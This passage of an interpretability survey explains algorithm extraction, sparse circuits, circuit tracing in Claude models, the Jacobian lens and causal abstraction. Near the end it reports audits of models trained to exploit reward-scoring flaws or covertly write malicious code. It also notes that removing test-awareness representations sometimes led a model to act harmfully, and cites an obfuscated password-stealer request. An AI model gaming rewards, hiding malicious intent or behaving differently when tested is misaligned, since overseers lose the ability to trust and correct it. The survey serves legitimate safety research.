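The two methods can be told apart in practice by their logits, which depend on the difference between a and b in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with ordinary attention tended towards the clock and networks with uniform attention towards the pizza, and that gradual changes to the architecture could cause an abrupt switch between the two. Some networks ran several copies of an algorithm in parallel. Both methods use circles in the embeddings, so finding circles there would not be enough to identify the algorithm.

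Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, set up a similar situation deliberately. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They then generated 100 transformer variants of each program, all of which were right at least 96% of the time. To compare two programs, they tested whether a model's internal representations resembled those of its own variants more than those of the other program's. On a scale from 0 (easy to tell apart) to 1 (indistinguishable), the sorting programs averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting programs. The behaviour is the same, so only the internal representations distinguish them. (Whether one network can have several correct explanations is a separate question.)

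### Turning a trained transformer into a program

Extracting the modular addition algorithm took manual work on one network. Huang and colleagues tried to automate the step from trained parameters to a program, in order to test a conjecture about length generalisation, the ability to handle longer inputs than those seen in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced a restricted dialect called RASP-L for this purpose. The conjecture is that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if the task has a short RASP-L program. If so, the models that generalise might contain such a program, and it should be possible to extract it.

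Their target language, D-RASP, uses softmax attention, as real transformers do, instead of RASP's equal weights. Its initial variables are each token's identity and each position's number. In the first layer, the residual stream is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so an attention score splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select` line with its own matrix. The token-with-token matrix is EᵀW_QK E, where E is the embedding matrix. This product has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so one can read from it which tokens attend to which. Kamath and colleagues similarly split attention scores into pairs of features, but here the split leaves no remainder, because the first layer receives only tokens and positions.

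Repeating this layer by layer gives a complete program. Huang and colleagues proved that this program computes exactly the same function as the original GPT-2-style transformer if one can replace each normalisation with a linear operation, as Baroni and colleagues did for GPT-2. They also proved that a restricted form of D-RASP, with rounded values and no position numbers, defines the same functions as C-RASP.

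The exact program is useless to a reader, however, because it contains a separate variable for every path through the model. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after four layers. Each head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables. The translation of one four-layer model had 16,201,616 lines. By the same count, GPT-2 small would need more than 10³² lines.

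The second step prunes the program in stages, so that it never has to be written out in full. A trainable gate on each connection determines whether to keep it or replace it with a constant. Training rewards agreement with the original model and penalises the number of connections. The method then replaces the remaining matrices and functions, where possible, with standard ones from a library, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position".

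Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. To match on an input, the program must make the same prediction as the model at every position that counted in training. This is strict for a single input, but an accepted program can still differ from the model on up to one input in ten. They acknowledge that the threshold is a matter of judgement.

For the task of naming the most frequent token in a string, the four-layer model's 16 million lines shrank to three. So did the 56 lines of a one-layer model:

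```
a1         = aggregate(v=token)
logits1    = project(a1)
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line averages over the whole text to get each token's frequency. The second uses these frequencies as logits, so the most frequent token is the top prediction.

The method recovered the induction algorithm described earlier from a model that copied strings of unique tokens, without being given the algorithm in advance. The sorting model, which writes its output one number at a time, attends to the smallest number larger than the last one written. This differs from both Weiss and colleagues' program and what their trained models seemed to do, although their models produced the whole sorted list in one pass.

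A program for brackets nested up to four deep shows how a transformer can count with averages. Attention gives each token's share of the text instead of its count. The start token occurs once, so its share is 1/n in a text of n tokens. The program permits another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the start token's share. Multiplying by n shows that this is the same as requiring fewer than four open brackets.

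### When the extraction fails

The models had trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and Huang and colleagues tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalised, and the method extracted programs from those that did. Extraction failed on the other three tasks, which were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. Of 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), models generalised on 14. Extraction succeeded on nine of those 14 and failed on the three languages where models did not generalise.

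The pattern is less tidy across random seeds. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, they trained ten models that differed only in the seed. Five of the tasks show the range:

| Task | Models that generalised | Models that yielded a program |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Copying strings in which each pair of tokens is unique | 10 | 7 |
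| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 |

Most models fit the conjecture, but a model can generalise without yielding a program, or yield a program without generalising. The ten models for the most-frequent-token task had seven different sets of remaining connections but shared one program. This supports explaining models with programs rather than circuits, since a program does not specify which head or layer performs the computation.

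Huang and colleagues interpret the failures as evidence that models which do not generalise contain no short program. This conclusion may be premature. The five failures on formal languages where models did generalise all came from normalisation, because no linear replacement for it preserved the model's behaviour. Such a model could still run a short algorithm that uses normalisation's changing scale. However, when Huang and colleagues pruned the failed models with the original normalisation in place, most still needed many connections, so normalisation is probably not the whole explanation.

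They also checked whether the method failed only because it had to reproduce chaotic mistakes on long inputs. They took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond that, and required the extracted program to match the model only on the short inputs. Three models now passed the first stage of extraction, but the other three still failed. So a network can solve a task almost perfectly on the inputs it trained on without having a short program that this method can find.

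These models all have at most four layers, and each learns one task. Huang and colleagues think a language model as a whole is unlikely to have a short program, because its training text is so varied. They find it plausible that such a model contains small programs for particular tasks, citing induction heads, but they have not tested this.

### Training with few connections

Another approach is to train a language model to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and zeroed all but the largest weights in every matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many dimensions.

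They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a target when every activation outside the circuit was replaced with its average. These circuits have much smaller parts than those in most earlier work. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or one dimension that a layer reads or writes, and an edge is one nonzero weight. At any task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuit alone severely damaged performance.

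The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as a key, so the end of the string attends to the opening mark. The head uses the second neuron's signal as a value, which copies the type of mark and determines the predicted closing mark. These operations are `select` and `aggregate` again, in a model trained on ordinary code. The circuit's components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task.

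A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, and a head averages that signal over the context to estimate how deeply the list is nested. A second head predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

One can predict a flaw in this algorithm without running the model. A short flat list with one opening bracket among 5 tokens averages 0.2, while a long nested list with two among 40 tokens averages only 0.05, even though it needs two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model fails on long nested lists. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues extracted avoids the failure on long nested lists because it compares its averages with the start token's share, which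 shrinks at the same rate.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The failure on long lists is better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit is, because the researchers predicted it for inputs they had not used to find the circuit, and they could have been wrong. That dense models fail too doesn't prove they use the same circuit, because other ways of averaging brackets would fail similarly.

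These examples may not generalise. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. They could only partly interpret the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. They also accept that replacing parts with their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

A larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Widening a sparse model improves the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model. They also say that more capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

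They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that convert activations between the two at every sub-layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and mapped the change across, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change for predicting a colon had a weaker effect. This early evidence suggests that a sparse model could help researchers study a dense one without replacing it.

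### Reading one weight at a time

The circuits cover only behaviours that someone thought to test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers and tried to describe when each one matters. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places.

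A good description covers the positions where the weight matters and leaves out the others. Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the description applies leaves a rise of 0.002, the description accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the description doesn't apply leaves a rise of 0.009, those positions account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75. A description that applies to more than half of all positions doesn't count.

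The results depend heavily on whether one tests the description on new text:

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture, same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

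The fairest comparison is between the two story models, where sparsity raises the share about sixfold. Part of the gap may arise because a single weight in a dense model has little effect. None of the sampled weights in Pythia-70m had a large effect on the loss, and small effects are hard to distinguish from noise. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that did have a large effect passed.

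Even so, most nonzero weights in the sparse models had no short description that held up. Some may have several uses that one function cannot capture, and others may matter too little to measure. The descriptions that did hold up cover only when a weight matters, not what it then contributes to the computation, so a complete set of them would still not be a program.

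## Tracing computations in large language models

Most of the programs and circuits described so far come from small models, or from models that researchers altered to make them easier to read. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to study a production model closer to its original state. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Circuit tracing describes the steps by which a model produced one token on one prompt, rather than giving a program that covers every input.

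### Replacing the feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers are the main obstacle to following features through a model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A sparse autoencoder doesn't help with this, because it describes the activations at one place in the model and not the computation between two places. A transcoder is trained to imitate that computation. It takes the layer's input, activates a few features, and adds up their output vectors to approximate the layer's real output.

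Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the features' activations and the estimated output are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

The matrices E read from the stream and the matrices D write to it. JumpReLU sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training minimises the squared error of ŷ_ℓ, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token. Its reconstruction error was about 22%.

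Cross-layer transcoder features can write to many layers at once, which shortens the explanation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does pass the concept along in seven steps, the shorter account gets the mechanism wrong. With ordinary transcoders, they also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer version hides.

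A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every feed-forward layer. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement's top token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, but agreement is still too low to treat the two models as equivalent.

### A graph for one prompt

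The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention weights and normalisation scales, and hold these fixed in the replacement. They also add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the real feed-forward output and the transcoder's estimate. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same logits as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

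The only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold in each feature. The input to each threshold is a sum with one term for every earlier feature, token embedding and error term. Feature s contributes a_s w_st to feature t, where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the total weight of all routes from s to t, both directly along the residual stream and through attention heads. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error terms and the most likely next tokens.

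Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, A² gives the influence along paths of two steps and A³ along paths of three, so the total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. It typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. The influence calculation uses absolute values, so two large contributions that cancel each other both count as influential.

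Researchers then name the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group features with similar roles by hand. Finally, they test the graph on the original model by setting a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation and checking whether later groups and the output change as the graph predicts. Some agreement with the graph is automatic, because the intervention fixes the feed-forward outputs over a range of layers and so prevents unexpected effects within that range. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

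### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains both an indirect and a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the indirect route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" separately activates features that promote naming a capital. Together, these activate features that promote "Austin". The direct route consists of positive edges from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, which bypass the "Texas" features.

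When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote naming a capital and left the "Texas" features largely intact. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model output something other than a capital.

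The researchers tested the middle step more directly by swapping the state. They traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and collected the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain this answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The second step must be able to take a state as input and return its capital. Similar swaps with places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit the circuit less well.

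The swap shows that the two-step route works when researchers force a different state into it. It does not measure how much the shortcut contributes to the original answer, and that contribution could be substantial.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computes the last digit. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activates features for a sum ending in 5. The paths combine to give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

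The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues give a neat argument for why the model needs such entries, once attention has brought both numbers to the equals sign. Before its threshold, a feature's activation f is a sum of one amount that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second, plus a constant. It follows that

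f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be positive for both pairs on the left. It would then also be positive for at least one pair on the right, although those pairs sum to 4 and 6. So no single feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers, and an intermediate layer of narrower features has to come first.

The interventions mostly fit this account. Suppressing the features for an approximate size did not change the last-digit path. Suppressing the feature for a first number ending in 6 left the size path mostly intact, and the model output 98 with high confidence, as if both numbers ended in 9. But suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

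When asked how it got 95, the model answered that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model computed 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before and no sign of the carrying procedure. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that no text describes. The model's answer describes how people are taught to add, and the model has no evident access to its own method. One prompt cannot show how common such mismatches are, but it shows that a model's report of its method is weak evidence about its mechanism.

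The model also uses the addition table outside arithmetic prompts. The same feature is active in a list of references when the next token is the year of an article in the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960 and the article is in volume 36, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The feature is therefore probably not just a by-product of the "calc" format, and the result fits the stronger claim that parts of a model have stable roles.

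### Heuristics and the helix

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by studying individual neurons in other language models. They described arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and raises the logits of answers that fit. No neuron computes the sum, but the right answer fits more of these patterns than any other answer does. Circuit tracing also maps the connections between these heuristics, so Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph rather than a bag.

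In early 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that a language model places numbers on a helix. One direction grows with the number's size, and several circles give its position within cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They proposed that the model adds by rotating along these circles, as in the clock method for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

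Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same computation at two levels. For example, a neuron might receive cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum. This equals 1 when s ends in 5 and is at most 0.81 otherwise, so if the neuron subtracts 0.9 and applies a ReLU, it fires only for sums ending in 5. The neuron fits the description of a heuristic, and it also reads one circle of the helix. According to Ameisen and colleagues, some of Haiku's features resemble neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark had fitted with periodic functions like this one.

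The accounts still predict different patterns of errors, because a pure clock would apply one rule to every pair of numbers, whereas heuristics can cover some pairs better than others. Haiku also has features for answers that begin with 9 or 95, which no small set of cycles describes. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's models, keeping only the helix's directions preserved much of the performance but not all. The helix seems to be a good description of how models represent numbers but only a partial one of how they combine them. Neither account supports the idea that the model completes one digit and carries the remainder to the next.

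### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues selected the Dallas and addition cases from their successes. They say that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then their account covered only a small fraction of the mechanism.

Many failures come from holding the attention weights fixed. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marking the correct option was active on that option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which probably depended on where its heads attended. A later method by Kamath and colleagues addresses part of this gap by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

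Error terms cause other failures. They have no inputs in the graph, so the trail stops when it reaches one. The model refused a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled spelling and capitals, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graph also leaves out inactive features by default, even though their inactivity can matter. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's features for being unable to answer a question. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

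Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Grouping features by hand gets around this, but the groups depend on the researcher's judgement and may differ between prompts.

Across many pairs of features, the influence a graph assigned between two features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing one on the other. The researchers also disturbed the corrected replacement and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Individual links are therefore fairly reliable over short distances, but a long chain of them has to be tested separately. Larger transcoders didn't solve this, and they made the direction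 of the changes slightly less accurate.

*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library for finding such circuits, which lets researchers elsewhere try the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations jointly replicated and extended the work.

### Concepts that a model could put into words

A newer method gives up the full graph and looks for the concepts that a model holds in its middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector affects another. For each layer ℓ, they averaged the effect of the stream on the final state at the same and later positions, over 1,000 texts:

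J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Gurnee and colleagues then multiply a stream vector by J_ℓ and apply the usual normalisation and unembedding. The result ranks the words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later, averaged over many contexts. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. They found the tuned lens less useful here because it tends to skip to the final answer.

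Each word in the vocabulary gets a direction in the stream at each layer, so the researchers can also swap two concepts by measuring the stream's coordinates along both directions and exchanging the two numbers, leaving everything else unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider", which isn't in the prompt, in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" and "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

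The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. The concept swaps had to happen earlier in the network to work, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

They interpret these directions using global workspace theory, from neuroscience. The theory holds that many specialised processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace available to all of them. Their claim about Claude concerns function, and they take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, mention in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026)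 that the paper changed partly in response to their questions.

The best evidence for a workspace is that changing the model's representation of a concept affects some tasks and not others. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the representation of "Spanish" captured by the lens with that of "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore have a second representation of the language, which the lens does not capture and which is enough for ordinary prediction.

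Removing the ten most active of these directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice knowledge questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. These are sequential steps in the ordinary sense, and patching experiments confirmed their order. This is compatible with the parallel paths in 36 + 59, because each step could still rely on heuristics to produce its result.

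The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its directions account for at most about 10% of the variance in the stream. Its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, either because those layers hold no such concepts or because the lens fails there. When the researchers applied one swap to 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, and it did particularly badly on numbers.

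The method also selects directions for their effect on the output, so we should expect them to have more effect than others. Gurnee and colleagues tried to address this by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept, a step that doesn't use the lens. They then split the average into a part inside the lens's directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they prevented the concept from re-entering the lens's directions, the remainder's effect fell to 6%. This is good evidence that the directions matter for two-step questions. The broader contrast between flexible and automatic tasks is harder to evaluate, because the researchers define automatic tasks partly as those that don't need these directions.

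The lens shows "spider" and then "8", but not how the model gets from one to the other. This is the larger gap for determining whether the model follows an algorithm. In Olah's comparison, the lens identifies some of the variables but not the instructions.

### Whether a short explanation exists

Some critics think the missing instructions could never fit into an explanation people can follow. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare language models to the weather and the brain, where countless weak interactions produce the behaviour and scientists rarely start from the smallest parts. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the behaviour of a modern model, whose parameters take up terabytes, the model could probably be far smaller. An explanation can leave out detail, but that detail handles unusual cases that no simple rule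 covers, and the risks often lie in those cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field's results have not held up. In one study of BERT, an older language model, a neuron appeared to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another. In a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, researchers spent months identifying the parts involved in a single task, but these parts explained less of the model's behavior when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons that researchers can detect and adjust.

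The compression argument makes a persuasive case against a short explanation of a whole model, which few researchers in the field now promise. Lindsey and colleagues call the complexity behind even simple responses their most consistent finding, and say that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe it faithfully. But a short explanation of one behaviour does not imply that the model could be smaller, since the same parameters also support thousands of other behaviours. An explanation can also be useful without being short. It may be enough that people can understand one part at a time, as with Olah's operating systems. The evidence so far is mixed on whether language models divide up in this way. The two paths for 36 + 59 are largely separate, but the six-piece circuit that Bushnaq and colleagues found depended heavily on what the rest of the model did.

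The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a graph for one prompt does not show where its explanation stops applying. Researchers find the exceptions only by testing more prompts. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs and the method as a stepping stone to better ones. That is a reasonable defence of continuing the research, but it gives no reason to expect later methods to cover the exceptions.

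Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew a different conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025. They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They proposed starting from a concrete safety problem and measuring progress on a proxy task, a test that researchers can run now and that stands in for the eventual goal. By this standard, a partial explanation is worth having if it helps someone do the task better than simpler methods would. Barez and colleagues treat this pragmatic approach and aiming for complete understanding as separate orientations within the field.

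The standard can also count against interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a DeepMind experiment in which sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Some results from the Jacobian lens look more promising. In a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In another, trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Removing representations such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that a model had recognised a test, sometimes led it to behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. But the first two models had been deliberately trained to misbehave, so the words could be checked against a known answer, which an auditor of a new model would not have.

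Circuit tracing is a partial method, so it is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed the computation that mattered.

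## When a network counts as implementing an algorithm

Someone who says that a network adds numbers by rotating points on a circle is claiming that it implements a particular algorithm. On the simplest account, a network implements an algorithm if its states can be matched with the algorithm's states so that both go through the same steps. Philosophers have known since at least the 1980s that this account is too permissive, because with enough freedom in the matching, any physical system would count as implementing any computation.

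### Matching states is too easy

Suppose an algorithm cycles through the states red, green and amber. A rock warming in the sun also passes through a series of states, each slightly different from the last. If we label the first state "red", the second "green", the third "amber", the fourth "red" again and so on, the rock has gone through the algorithm's steps in order. Philosophers call arguments of this kind triviality arguments, and Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made them famous.

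David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such a labelling leaves out causation. On his account, each component of an algorithm's state must correspond to a distinct part of the system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do, including under conditions that never occurred. If pressing a button would have turned the light red, some part of the rock must correspond to the button, and changing that part must put the rock into a state labelled "red". The labels come only from the order in which the rock's states happened to occur, so there is no reason to expect the rock to meet this requirement.

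Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop this reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, using newer tools for reasoning about causes. They assume that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, which some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny. The assumption is at least convenient for neural networks, because researchers can change any activation and run the network again.

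### Causal abstraction on a small network

A causal model consists of variables and a rule for each variable that computes its value from others. One can describe both a network L and an algorithm H in this way. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if there is a translation τ from network states to algorithm states, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm, such that

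τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in some chosen set. Here Run(L_i) is the state the network reaches when one runs it under intervention i. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. Two identical shapes and two identical faces call for a "yes", and so do two different shapes and two different faces. With inputs of 0 or 1, a natural algorithm is

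B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

Their hand-built network has two hidden layers. The first computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, the second layer holds ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

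A network state translates into a state of the algorithm as follows. B₁ is 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ is 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C is 1 if y is 0. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches. The first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), so p = 1, q = 0 and y = 0.01, which translates to C = 0. The algorithm has B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, so it also gives C = 0.

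Running the network on (0, 0, 1, 0) gives h₃ = 1 and h₄ = 0. If we put these values into the run on the original input, p and q are both 1. The sum inside the last ReLU is then −1.98, so y = 0 and C = 1. In the algorithm, this patch corresponds to setting B₂ to 0, which makes B₁ and B₂ equal and also gives C = 1. The network's output therefore matches the algorithm's under this patch, even though the correct answer for the original input is 0.

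This is called activation patching, or an interchange intervention in work on causal abstraction. Interchange accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. In the example it is 100%, because p and q can each only be 0 or 1, and the network's output matches the algorithm's in all four cases.

### Changing the variables

Trained networks are seldom this tidy. Geiger and colleagues recount that researchers trained a network on a version of the same task and found no sets of neurons that behaved like B₁ and B₂, but when they rotated the activations of a hidden layer, some of the new coordinates did. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, a method that learns an invertible map φ from activations to new coordinates. It applies φ to the activations from two inputs, copies some coordinates from one to the other, applies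 φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. The method adjusts φ until the network's output matches the algorithm's.

A rotation is a modest change if features are directions in activation space, but the definition permits any invertible map, and some give strange results. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which D₁ records whether A₁ equals A₂, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. Nothing uses D₁. A map can still recover the original algorithm by letting B₁ be D₁ and setting B₂ to 1 when D₁ equals D₂. To imitate setting B₁ to 1, the experimenter fixes D₁ at 1 and also replaces D₂'s rule with "1 if A₃ = A₄". The output then matches the algorithm's, but only because the experimenter has rewritten D₂. Most people would say this circuit does not follow the algorithm.

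### Any network, any algorithm

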